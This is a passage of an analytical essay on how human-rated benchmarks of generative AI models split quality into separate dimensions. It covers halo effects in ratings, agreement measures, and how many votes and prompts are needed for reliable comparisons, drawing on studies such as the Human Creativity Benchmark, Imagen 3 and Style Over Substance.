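| FLASK (2023) | Text | 12 skills | 10 subject areas | 1,740 instructions | Raters or a model judge |
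| HealthBench (2025) | Text | 5 axes | 7 themes | 5,000 conversations | A model judge with physicians' rubrics |

### Where the lists come from

Many lists of dimensions start from earlier papers, as Rapidata's three questions did. Ye and colleagues adapted FLASK's skills from a 2021 classification of skills for answering questions and understanding texts. Borrowing saves work and makes results easier to compare, but a borrowed list reflects its original purpose. FLASK has three skills for logic and none for tone or humour, so two birthday poems could get the same scores even if everyone prefers one.

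Researchers can also start from a general idea of quality and divide it into dimensions, as Huang and colleagues did for VBench, but they may overlook faults that become important later. The original 16 dimensions included no test of human anatomy, and the team acknowledged leaving out safety and equality. VBench++ (2024) added trustworthiness, and VBench-2.0 added anatomy.

Available software also limits which dimensions a benchmark can test. For human interaction, Zheng and colleagues used prompts about physical contact, such as a handshake, because a model judge can recognize contact more reliably than it can recognize two people having a picnic. They avoided lip-syncing for a similar reason. These choices should make the scores more accurate, but the scores don't measure whether a model can produce convincing dialogue, which a film-maker may need.

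Dimensions can also come from what experts say they look for. HealthBench's physicians wrote criteria for particular conversations, which can capture requirements that no general list would include. In *Xpertbench* (2026), an AI model drafts the rubric for each task and experts revise it, usually into 15 to 40 true-or-false points. The experts then assign each point to a dimension from a fixed list. Starting from a draft is faster, but experts may be less likely to notice what it omits. Experts also can't speak for every user, since a patient may care about reassurance that a physician forgets to mention. People also don't always know what influences their judgments. Few raters would list a confident tone as a virtue, yet Hosking and colleagues found that it made raters miss errors.

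Arena's clusters come from data about what people request, and Liang and colleagues also based WeGenBench's scenes on real use. Portraits make up 19.7% of the Chinese general prompts, while no kind of scene exceeds 11% of the English ones. Because such lists reflect demand among existing users, they can miss rare but important uses, such as medical diagrams, and may leave out people whose language or work the site serves badly.

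Clustering prompts can't show which qualities make people prefer one output to another. Researchers can estimate that from votes, as Li and colleagues did with 29 properties. Someone still has to choose the properties, because a statistical method can merge criteria that turn out to be the same but can't find one that nobody scored.

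## Do separate scores change which model comes first?

A buyer who plans to use only one model cares mostly about first place. In Rapidata's 2024 test, Flux.1 ranked first on preference, coherence and alignment, so separate scores changed only the order below it. Later tests had more mixed results. The most detailed one asked working designers to vote on outputs and then rate the same outputs on three criteria.

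### The Human Creativity Benchmark

Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, tested AI models on the kinds of jobs that clients give to freelance designers. Most of the researchers work for Contra, a marketplace for freelance creatives, and they recruited the raters from its members. In November 2025 they had surveyed 50 members, and those who used AI tools tended to work in three stages. The benchmark copies these stages:

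- **Ideation:** finding a direction worth developing.
- **Mockup:** turning the chosen direction into a concrete design.
- **Refinement:** making small corrections to a design that is nearly finished.

It compares four models in each of five domains: advertising images, brand images, product videos, website landing pages, and desktop apps. Each domain had about six prompts at each stage, and each model made one output per prompt. Twenty-eight professionals from 13 countries rated the outputs without knowing which model had made each one.

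For each prompt, a rater compared all six pairs of the four outputs and chose the one they preferred in each pair. They then rated every output from 1 to 5 on alignment (which the paper calls prompt adherence), usability (whether a professional could use the output for the job) and visual appeal. Because raters chose between outputs before rating them, their choices may have influenced their ratings and made the three criteria look more alike than they are.

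### Two kinds of win rate

The paper reports two kinds of "win rate". One is how often a model came first when a rater compared the four outputs. The other is the model's share of head-to-head votes, which averages 50% across the four models. The table shows the leader on each measure.

| Domain | Measure | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | First places | GPT Image 1.5, 33% | GPT Image 1.5, 40% | Seedream 4.5, 37% |
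| Ad images | Head-to-head | GPT Image 1.5, 58% | GPT Image 1.5, 66% | GPT Image 1.5 and Seedream 4.5, 58% each |
| Brand images | First places | Gemini 3 Image, 38% | Gemini 3 Image, 50% | Gemini 3 Image, 42% |
| Brand images | Head-to-head | GPT Image 1.5, 63% | Gemini 3 Image, 63% | Gemini 3 Image, 66% |
| Product videos | First places | Veo 3.1, 42% | Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0, 33% each | Grok Imagine, 36% |
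| Product videos | Head-to-head | Veo 3.1, 61% | Kling 3.0, 61% | Grok Imagine, 56% |
| Landing pages | First places | Claude Opus 4.6, 53% | Gemini 3.1, 47% | Claude Opus 4.6, 30% |
| Landing pages | Head-to-head | Claude Opus 4.6, 80% | Gemini 3.1, 69% | Claude Opus 4.6, 60% |
| Desktop apps | First places | Claude Opus 4.6, 60% | Claude Opus 4.6, 40% | GPT 5.3, 40% |

No model led all three stages for videos, landing pages or desktop apps. Gemini 3 Image had the most first places at all three stages for brand images, and GPT Image 1.5 led or tied for the lead in head-to-head votes at all three for ad images. Hopkins and colleagues nevertheless report that no model led all three stages in any domain.

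Even with preference votes alone, the leading model can depend on whether the operator counts first places or head-to-head wins, because only head-to-head wins reflect the order of the lower places. In the ideation stage for brand images, Gemini 3 Image came first more often than GPT Image 1.5 (38% to 33%) but won only 49% of its head-to-head votes, compared with 63% for GPT Image 1.5. When Gemini's images didn't come first, they usually came third or last. A designer who generates several options and keeps the best might prefer Gemini, while one who needs a decent image on the first try might prefer GPT Image 1.5.

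### Which changes could be chance?

Hopkins and colleagues used the Friedman test to check whether the four models' ratings differed by more than chance would explain. In six of the 15 combinations of domain and stage, there was no significant difference at the 5% level, so those ratings are compatible with all four models being equally good. The six are the later stages, mockup and refinement, for videos, landing pages and desktop apps, the three domains where the reported change of leader is least ambiguous.

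The change in video is harder to dismiss. Veo 3.1's share of first places corresponds to 15 of 36 in ideation but only 3 of 36 in refinement, while Grok Imagine went from 4 to 13. Veo's average rating for alignment fell from 3.84 in ideation (3.81 in the paper's full table) to 2.78 in refinement, the lowest of the four models. According to the designers' comments, Veo tended to add new elements when they asked for a specific edit, which may explain the fall. This large a drop in first places would be unlikely by chance if the 36 rankings were independent, but they covered only about six prompts at each stage, so a few difficult prompts could have had a large effect.

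Adding up the three stages almost completely hides this change. Veo and Kling each have 30 of the 108 first places, and Grok Imagine and Seedance 1.5 each have 24, so someone who saw only these totals would have no reason to avoid Veo for edits.

However, a separate preference ranking for each stage would have been enough to detect Veo's decline, even without scores on individual criteria. Its ratings for usability (3.81 to 3.00) and visual appeal (3.78 to 2.89) also fell.

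### Does the criterion change the leader?

Comparing the ratings within one stage is a better test of separate criteria, because the prompts, outputs and raters stay the same. For ad images in the refinement stage, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image almost tied on alignment, averaging 4.00 and 4.03. Seedream led on visual appeal, 3.90 to 2.97, and on usability, 4.23 to 3.53, and had 11 first places to Gemini's 4. From the votes alone, Google could have learned that its model was losing, but not that it followed the prompts about as well as Seedream did.

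A large difference on one criterion doesn't necessarily change the leader. Across the 15 combinations of domain and stage, the averages for alignment, usability and visual appeal give these results:

| Comparison of the three rankings | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Same leader and same order below it | 3 |
| Same leader, different order below it | 6 |
| Different leaders | 6 |

(One of the first three has a tie for second place on one criterion.)

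The six combinations with different leaders are weaker evidence than they seem. For desktop apps in mockup, for example, Claude led on alignment, GPT 5.3 on usability and Gemini on visual appeal, each by less than a tenth of a point. Most averages come from about 30 ratings. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point, the averages of two equally good models could differ by up to half a point by chance.

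A real trade-off requires each model to be clearly ahead on at least one criterion. In five of the six combinations, at least one of the competing leads was 0.16 points or less. The exception was ad images in ideation, where GPT Image 1.5 led Seedream 4.5 by 0.57 points on alignment and trailed it by 0.34 on visual appeal. If only those two criteria matter, GPT Image 1.5 is the better choice when alignment gets more than 37% of the weight. Even this trade-off may not be real, because the difference in visual appeal could be due to chance.

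The model with the most first-place votes usually also had the highest average ratings. Counting ties, it came top for usability in 13 of the 15 combinations, for visual appeal in 12 and for alignment in 10. A buyer who cared only about alignment would therefore have chosen a different model from the voters' favourite in a third of the combinations, though often one that scored only slightly higher.

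### Shared standards and taste

Hopkins and colleagues argue that averages also hide the difference between shared professional standards and personal taste. Designers largely agree that illegible text is a fault, but they can disagree about whether a dark, dramatic photograph suits a jewellery advert without anyone being wrong. The paper calls such agreement convergence and such disagreement divergence.

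One advert by Flux 2 Pro got usability ratings from 2 to 5 and appeal ratings from 1 to 4. One designer found it "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. For the same prompt, every rater gave GPT Image 1.5's advert the same alignment score, and they nearly agreed on its usability. Averages don't show this difference in agreement. An image that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 has the same average as an image that everyone scores 3, even though half the raters liked the first image very much.

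To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's $W$, which is 0 when raters' rankings cancel out and 1 when they are identical. Suppose $m$ raters rank $n$ outputs. Add up the ranks that each output $i$ receives to get $R_i$, and write $\bar R$ for the average of these sums. Then, if there are no ties,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

For example, if five raters rank four outputs and the rank sums are 8, 11, 14 and 17, the average is 12.5 and the squared differences from it add up to 45. This gives $W=12\times45/(25\times60)=0.36$. Five people who ranked the outputs at random would get 0.2 on average, so 0.36 is only modest agreement.

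| Domain | Ideation | Mockup | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad images | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.549 |
| Landing pages | 0.484 | 0.293 | 0.333 |

Raters agreed more about ad images as the work moved from ideation to refinement. Only 3% of comments mentioned typography in ideation, compared with about 34% in refinement, and it is easier to agree on whether a headline is readable than on whether an idea is exciting. Raters agreed less about landing pages as the work progressed. They tended to favour the same output in ideation, but by refinement all four models averaged roughly 3.9 to 4.4 on every criterion, and designers increasingly explained their choices by personal preference.

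The top-ranked model is probably a good choice for most designers when they agree, but when they disagree because of taste, it is only the most popular choice. Another designer may then have good reason to pick the model in third place. Hopkins and colleagues recommend that developers make models reliable on shared standards but let users steer them in matters of taste.

The researchers found more agreement on alignment than on visual appeal, as the distinction predicts. But careless or confused ratings also lower agreement, so disagreement doesn't always reflect taste. The researchers also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, for each model at each stage. It was below zero in 12 of 60 cases, which means that raters agreed less than chance would predict. Asking the same people to rate the same outputs again would help distinguish taste from careless or confused rating,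 because someone with a settled taste should give similar answers both times.

### How much data is there?

The paper reports about 15,000 judgements: 5,940 votes, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments. The released files contain only 3,174 votes and 2,247 comments.

The published shares of first places correspond to 495 complete rankings of four outputs. At six votes per ranking, that makes 2,970 votes, exactly half the reported number, so the researchers may have counted each vote twice, once for each model. The reported number of ratings fits without doubling, since 495 rankings of four outputs on three criteria make 5,940 ratings. If the votes were double-counted, the study has about 12,600 judgements. The released ratings file has 2,116 rows, each covering three criteria, which makes 6,348 ratings, slightly more than the paper reports.

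None of this changes the averages, but the small number of people and prompts matters more. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that having few raters limits the statistical significance of their results, and that they didn't generate several outputs for each prompt to see how much a model's work varies. Anthropic and OpenAI have also both released newer models than the ones tested.

### Google's separate questions

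In an older test with far more data, Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) compared the company's new image model with five others, including Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, using 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people. Google asked about each criterion separately so that a rater's answer to one question wouldn't influence the next.

For overall preference, raters saw the prompt and chose the image they would rather get from an image tool. For alignment, they chose the image that better captured the prompt's intent, and Google told them to try to ignore defects. For visual appeal, they chose the more appealing image without seeing the prompt. Each pair of models got 2,500 ratings per question on each set of prompts, enough to estimate a win rate to within about two percentage points.

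| Prompt set | Overall preference | Alignment | Visual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench, 1,600 prompts | Imagen 3, by a clear margin | Imagen 3, by a clear margin | Midjourney v6, very narrowly |
| DrawBench, 200 prompts | Imagen 3, by a smaller margin | Imagen 3, by a smaller margin | Midjourney v6, narrowly |
| DALL-E 3's test set, 170 prompts | Imagen 3, very narrowly | Three models about level | Midjourney v6, by a clear margin |

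This is better evidence that which model leads can depend on the criterion, because Midjourney led on appeal with all three sets of prompts. As in Rapidata's test, however, hiding the prompt meant an image could win on appeal without following it.

How much the change matters depends on the prompts. On GenAI-Bench, Imagen 3 had a large lead on alignment and was just slightly behind Midjourney on appeal, so only a buyer who cared almost entirely about appeal had a reason to choose Midjourney. On DALL-E 3's prompts, Midjourney had a much larger advantage in appeal and Imagen 3 led only slightly in overall preference, so a buyer who mainly wanted attractive pictures had a good reason to ignore the overall ranking.

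Google also tested how accurately models followed long descriptions, which averaged 136 words. Raters in pilot tests found it too hard to check an image against so much text, so Google showed them the photograph that the text described and asked which generated image had more similar content. Imagen 3 led the runner-up by 114 Elo points. This result would have given a buyer who writes long prompts a much stronger reason to choose Imagen 3 than the ordinary alignment scores did.

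In December 2024, Google tested an updated Imagen 3 on GenAI-Bench against a larger field that included five newer competitors. This time, the same model led on all three of overall preference, alignment and visual quality. Google was testing its own model both times, but the first result was not entirely flattering, which makes that result somewhat more credible.

### Votes beside a critique

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026), released in November, covers newer models and has three separate rankings. It uses 33 real client briefs from Contra's marketplace. In 4,311 blind votes, 68 professional designers compared designs by 16 AI entries and by human professionals. These votes produce an Elo ranking. The other two rankings come from a design critique with a 35-part rubric and a "slop detector", which looks for patterns typical of generic AI design.

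An unreleased system called Gestalt leads the votes with 1,931 points, ahead of the human designs with 1,739 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,713. The models in third to eighth place are only 75 points apart, and the confidence intervals for their win rates all overlap. GPT-6 Astra, in eighth place, is 204 points ahead of Qwen3.8 Max in ninth.

The critique broadly agrees with the designers. Contra Labs reports a correlation of 0.94 between the rubric scores and the designers' ratings of the models, but the gap in the middle of the table makes a high correlation easy to achieve. A rubric that gave the top eight entries one score and the bottom nine another would have a correlation of 0.91 with the Elo scores. The 0.94 therefore shows that the critique can tell strong entries from weak ones, but gives little evidence about whether it would agree with the designers' ratings on which entry comes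 first or on the order of third to eighth place.

The slop detector could catch repetition that votes miss, because a voter who sees one tidy website can't tell whether the model uses the same layout for every client. A company that needs a single page may not mind the repetition, but an agency with 50 clients would. The vote ranking could therefore be a poor guide for the agency even if it is right about which page looks better.

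### How often does first place change?

Whether separate scores change which model comes first depends partly on how many models and criteria a benchmark has. None of HEIM's 26 models was best on all 12 aspects. With four to eleven models and three closely related criteria, one model often leads on all three. This happened in Rapidata's test, Google's December 2024 test, and nine of the 15 combinations in the Human Creativity Benchmark. In six of those nine, the order of the other models differed between criteria.

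Some apparent changes in first place are ties. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports 863 comparisons made by 13 professionals for Everypixel, which sells access to several image models. The overall ranking put GPT Image 2 above real photographs. When raters compared the two directly for photographic plausibility, they chose the photograph 51.7% of the time, which is too close to 50% to establish a winner.

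The kind of task seems to change the leader more than the criterion does. Springboards found no clear winner among 16 models when 678 advertising and marketing professionals made 11,012 comparisons of the models' ideas, and the rankings shifted with the brand, culture and task. Two current leaderboards differ more. Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking in November 2026 but is twelfth of 17 on the Frontier Design Benchmark, where it wins 36% of its comparisons. The raters and rival models also differ, so the task may not explain the whole drop. Still, a design agency that chose the leader of the text ranking would have passed over at least nine AI systems that professional designers preferred for design work.

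## How reliable are the separate scores?

An agency that needs accurate posters can use a separate alignment score only if the raters judged alignment. They may instead have given their favorite picture high scores on everything, in which case three scores contain little more information than one. Each dimension also needs its own votes, so a benchmark that splits a fixed number of votes among many dimensions measures each of them less precisely.

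### The halo effect

Long before generative AI, researchers found halo effects in human ratings, where a general impression influences every separate score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work by Thorndike from 1920 and Cooper from 1981. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) defines halo as correlation between a rater's separate scores beyond what true quality explains. This qualification matters because good qualities often go together. A model that draws hands well may also follow prompts well, so accurate scores for coherence and alignment would be correlated even without a halo effect.

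Raters asked to judge one quality may also be influenced by others. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference", and everyone then rated how attractive each face was. The researchers compared how people ranked the two real photographs in each set, which should be about equally realistic. Under both instructions, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other.

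Asking people to rank by quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced the effect of attractiveness only slightly. Mannering and colleagues used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard contest between attractive AI faces and less attractive real ones. The AI faces led by 131 Elo points when people ranked by aesthetic preference and by 117 when they ranked by quality. In another contest, the real faces were the more attractive ones, but by a much smaller margin. They led by 24 points on aesthetics and trailed by 3 on quality.

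### Answers with deliberate mistakes

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023; published at a conference in 2025) tested separate questions on answers with known faults. For each of 40 general questions, GPT-4 wrote six kinds of answer, each in a version of about 100 words and another of about 50. An answer could be correct, contain one minor, several minor or several major factual errors, or imitate an English learner who makes spelling or grammatical mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and an invented mixture of flute-playing and yoga. The researchers checked the answers and edited them where necessary.

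The 12 kinds of answer form 66 pairs, which make 5,280 comparisons across 40 questions and both left-right orders. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 experienced workers judged these comparisons and had to wait 20 seconds before each choice. Twenty experts, all with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, judged a sample of 200. GPT-4 also acted as a judge.

At first, the judges only chose the better answer. In the crowd's votes, long answers with several major factual errors had an Elo rating of 1025, compared with 970 for short correct answers. At those ratings, the long answer should win about 58% of votes against the short one. The experts preferred the short correct answers, which had a rating of 1029 in their votes, compared with 892 for the long answers with errors.

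Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately and calculated an Elo rating for each. They call this method the Multi-Elo Rating System. The table compares the overall ratings with those for accuracy.

| Answer | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy | Experts, overall | Experts, accuracy | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1056 | 1162 | 1180 | 1482 | 1200 |
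| Correct, short | 970 | 963 | 1029 | 1040 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1036 | 1024 | 1044 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major errors, short | 937 | 955 | 832 | 787 | 710 | 746 |

Asking about accuracy separately helped GPT-4. It rated long answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones when it judged answers overall, but 165 points below them when it judged accuracy.

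The crowd didn't improve. It still rated the long answers with minor errors above the short correct ones, and it saw almost no difference in accuracy between short answers that were correct and short answers with several major errors. Even the experts thought that long answers with several minor errors were about as accurate as short correct ones. (With only about 33 comparisons for each kind of answer, though, differences of 100 points between the experts' overall ratings could easily be chance.)

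The comparison between people and GPT-4 was unequal because GPT-4 got a separate query for each dimension, while the human judges answered all three questions on one form, which makes a halo effect more likely. Asking judges about accuracy also doesn't make them look up facts, so the crowd might have missed the errors even with a separate form for each dimension.

GPT-4 didn't fully separate the dimensions either. For language, it gave long correct answers 1415 points and long answers with several major factual errors 995, although the answers with factual errors had no deliberate language mistakes. Some of that gap may be justified, because the definition of language included coherence and tone, and advice about flute yoga, for example, may be weak on both. But that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 420 points.

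### What a correlation can show

Public datasets in which people rated the same outputs on several dimensions make it easy to calculate how closely the ratings agree. Interpreting the result is harder. Suppose that real alignment and real coherence each have a variance of 1, and that their correlation across outputs is $\rho$. Each score also includes the rater's general impression, with variance 1 and weight $h$, and random error with variance $s^2$. If the impression is unrelated to either quality, the two scores have a covariance of $\rho+h^2$ and each has a variance of $1+h^2+s^2$. Their correlation is therefore

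$$r=\frac{\rho+h^2}{1+h^2+s^2}.$$

Very different situations can produce a correlation of 0.5:

| Situation | $\rho$ | $h^2$ | $s^2$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The qualities are related and raters judge them perfectly | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The qualities are unrelated and raters have a strong halo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The qualities are identical and the ratings are noisy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

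A high correlation is therefore not proof of a halo, and a low one doesn't prove that raters kept the dimensions apart.

Correlations between criteria vary widely in real ratings. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people scored each of 21,362 chatbot answers on five attributes. In *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), 20 trained raters scored 33,600 AI-generated videos on five aspects. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) found that most pairs of criteria had a correlation below 0.5 in human ratings from six kinds of text task.

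| Source | Ratings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Correctness and helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.94 |
| Wang and colleagues | Coherence and helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Verbosity and helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.06 |
| He and colleagues | Visual quality and consistency over time in videos | 0.6 |
| *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* | Interestingness and enjoyability of dialogue | 0.76 |
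| *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* | Fluency and adequacy of translations | 0.69 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness predicts helpfulness so well because nearly all the answers were coherent, so their helpfulness depended on factual accuracy. Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, so it had little room to vary. Coherence correlated more strongly with helpfulness (0.63) in the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), which used a weaker model's answers. The correlation between two dimensions can therefore change when the models change, even if raters behave as before.

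Comparing different raters can help separate a halo from a real relationship. In HelpSteer2, the agreement between annotators was 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaging three annotators' scores raises their reliability to about $3\times0.79/(1+2\times0.79)=0.92$. If annotators' errors on the two attributes were independent, the correlation between the averages couldn't exceed about 0.92, even if correctness and helpfulness were the same thing. The actual correlation was 0.94, so some of the same errors probably affected both scores. The excess is small, but the true limit is probably lower than 0.92 because the researchers kept the annotations that agreed best.

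The instructions can also create a correlation. The video raters' guidelines said that a large deformation during movement should lower the score for visual quality as well as consistency, so part of the 0.6 correlation was by design. The guidelines told raters to ignore visual quality and content when scoring the amount of motion, and the motion scores had very low correlations with all the others. This suggests that raters can score a dimension separately when it is easy to see and the instructions are clear, though motion is probably an easy case.

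There is also evidence that people distinguish between coherence and alignment. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Liang, He and colleagues had three people score each of 18,000 images for plausibility (similar to coherence), alignment, aesthetics and overall quality. They found that scores from PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, had a correlation of 0.35 with alignment and 0.01 with plausibility. Random ratings can't explain the low correlation with plausibility, because a model trained on the plausibility ratings predicted new ones with a correlation of 0.69. If raters had scored only a general impression, PickScore should have predicted both dimensions about equally well.

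### Separate tasks and hidden prompts

*RankME* (2018) tested whether a different procedure reduces the correlation between the separate scores. Crowd workers judged 300 short texts that three systems had written from structured data. In one version, workers saw the data and rated a text's informativeness, naturalness and overall quality in a single task. In the other, each criterion had its own task, and workers who judged naturalness didn't see the data. The researchers tried a six-point scale and a ranking method in which workers scored several texts relative to a reference text.

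| Correlation | One task | Separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality, six-point scale | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Naturalness and quality, ranking method | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Informativeness and quality, six-point scale | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Informativeness and quality, ranking method | 0.55 | 0.74 |

The 0.54 correlation in the first row looks like a halo effect. Workers who scored everything in one task hardly agreed with one another on naturalness (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement) or quality (0.02), so real differences between the texts can't explain a correlation that strong. It must come from the workers, either because each worker's general impression of a text influenced all its scores or because some workers gave higher scores than others on everything.

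Separate tasks removed that correlation. With the six-point scale, this isn't very convincing, because agreement on naturalness was still only 0.12 and random error alone would have kept the correlation low. The ranking method provides better evidence, because agreement rose from 0.11 to 0.42 for naturalness and from 0.10 to 0.68 for quality, yet the correlation between the two scores was close to zero.

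However, informativeness and quality became more closely related. The researchers suggest this is because workers saw the data when judging both. For naturalness, the experiment both introduced a separate task and hid the data, so it's unclear which change made the difference. The organizers of a contest for such systems nevertheless adopted both changes, as *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes.

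In *GeneVA* (2025), raters gave AI videos lower quality scores when they thought the videos didn't match the prompt. This could be a halo effect, in which the mismatch itself lowers the quality score, or prompts that are hard to follow may also produce worse-looking videos. Hiding the prompt from raters prevents this halo effect, but it can also reward a model for generating something easier than what was requested.

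### Pointing to the fault

Another approach is to have raters identify faults before they give scores. Liang and colleagues asked people to mark the places in a picture that were implausible or didn't match the prompt, then mark the prompt words the picture got wrong, and then give scores. In about 85% of cases, all three raters were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. The study had no control group that skipped the marking, so it doesn't show how much the marking helped.

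The order of the steps may matter. Kuhlmann-Joergensen asked people to tap the faulty places only in images that had already received low scores. Because the marks came after the scores, they can explain a low score but can't prevent a halo effect from influencing it.

For text, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds yes-or-no boxes under each rating. Under correctness, for example, annotators can tick that an answer contains false information, lacks key information or refuses without good reason. Someone who dislikes an answer's tone has to find a specific fault to tick. A halo effect can still occur, since raters in Hosking and colleagues' study marked more factual errors in answers to the wrong request.

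### Experts and model judges

Experts were better than the crowd at spotting major factual errors in Wu and Aji's test, but training doesn't remove the halo effect. Sunkavalli studied the scores that trained people and AI models gave to school essays. He estimated how good each essay was and how strict each rater was, subtracted what those estimates predicted, and measured the correlation between what was left of the scores. On two sets of English essays, this correlation was between 0.36 and 0.59 for the trained people. For the AI models, it ranged from 0.07 to 0.58, with medians of 0.19 and 0.37 on the two sets. On each set, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two people.

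These figures depend heavily on the method. When Sunkavalli analysed the human raters without the models, the human correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26. An earlier comparison, which used different essays for people and models, had suggested that the models might have the stronger halo. Sunkavalli therefore considers it unresolved whether people or models have the stronger halo.

Model judges do better when each dimension gets a separate query than when one query covers them all. In a test with six inexpensive models, separate queries lowered the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Separate queries are also the simplest explanation of why GPT-4 did well in Wu and Aji's test while the crowd, who rated everything on one form, did not.

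Separate queries don't fix a judge's other faults, such as marking too strictly or too leniently. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's main test differed by up to 219 points in how strictly they marked the same Portuguese essays on a 1,000-point scale. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced version 4.5 as judge, the average score fell by 133 points. A benchmark that changes its judge therefore needs to rescore its older models, or a newly added model could look worse because the new judge is stricter. Repeating the same query makes the score more stable but doesn't remove the bias.

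### How many votes does one comparison need?

Even perfect raters need enough votes. Suppose that model X really wins a share $\tfrac12+\delta$ of votes against model Y, and that the votes are independent. With $n$ votes, the observed share has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt n$. At the usual 5% level, the test reports a difference if the observed share is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have an 80% chance of passing that limit, called 80% power, the true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors further away. This gives

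$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\frac{0.5}{\sqrt n},\qquad n\approx\frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses the same formula with 90% power, which raises the 1.96 in the second equation to 2.63.

| True win rate | Votes needed for 80% power | For 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many votes. The Human Creativity Benchmark compared each pair of models about 33 times at each stage in each domain. This is enough to detect a difference when one model wins roughly 74% of the time, but most of the differences between its models were much smaller.

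In Lee's analysis of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, the median pair had a win rate of about 82% and needed 26 votes for 90% power. Only six pairs had win rates within ten points of 50%, and three of those needed about 500 votes or more. These figures support a narrower claim than Lee's conclusion that most preference comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than researchers typically collect.

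The vote was close in 14% of comparisons in an image dataset and 41% in a computer code dataset. Both figures are rough because the study included comparisons with as few as ten votes, where a 6–4 result counts as close whatever the true win rate is.

The warning still applies to the top of a leaderboard, where the models are closest and readers care most about the order. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead on Arena in November 2026 corresponds to a 51% win rate, so testing it directly would take about 19,000 votes. Lee is also right that failing to find a difference doesn't show that two models are equal. A test with 200 votes will usually miss a true win rate of 55%.

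### More votes or more prompts?

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but votes on the same two images aren't. If one image has a cat with two tails, 26 people will tend to vote the same way, and their votes are weak evidence of whether the model usually draws one tail.

Suppose X's chance of winning varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Two votes on the same prompt then have a correlation of $c=0.2^2/0.25=0.16$, and $k$ votes on that prompt are worth only

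$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent votes. For 26 votes, this comes to 5.2. The next table shows what it takes to detect a 52% win rate with 80% power.

| Votes per prompt | Prompts needed | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 26 | 940 | 24,500 |
| 100 | 830 | 82,600 |

However many votes each prompt gets, the requirement never falls below about 785 prompts. Rapidata's 2024 test had 282. Each pair of models received 117,312 votes per question, but with this much variation between prompts, those votes would be equivalent to only about 1,740 independent ones. That is enough to detect a win rate of about 53.4%, but not the 51% results that decided second place on coherence. The votes are good evidence of which images people preferred on those 282 prompts, but much weaker evidence of what they would prefer on new ones.

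Repeated prompts are less of a problem on open leaderboards because visitors write their own. In the Chatbot Arena data, Lee found that the same two models were almost never compared twice on the same prompt, so correcting for repeated prompts made practically no difference.

Lee also argues that a fixed set of well-chosen questions makes differences easier to detect, citing results that varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set. But Chatbot Arena has only one vote per prompt, so every result is either 0% or 100%, while MT-Bench averages several votes per question. That difference alone would make Chatbot Arena look more variable.

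### More dimensions, more false differences

A test at the 5% level finds a difference between two equally good models one time in twenty. The more dimensions a benchmark compares them on, the more likely it is to show at least one false difference. If the tests are independent, that probability is $1-0.95^D$ for $D$ dimensions. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, but each test then needs more votes to detect the same real difference.

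| Dimensions | Chance of a false difference without correction | Votes per dimension to detect 55%, with correction | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 785 | 785 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,050 | 3,100 |
| 16 | 56% | 1,440 | 23,000 |

These figures are for one pair of models. Four models form six pairs, so a benchmark with three dimensions makes 18 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, about one of those comparisons would show a false difference on average. With a halo effect, false differences tend to occur together, which lowers the chance of getting at least one but doesn't change the average number.

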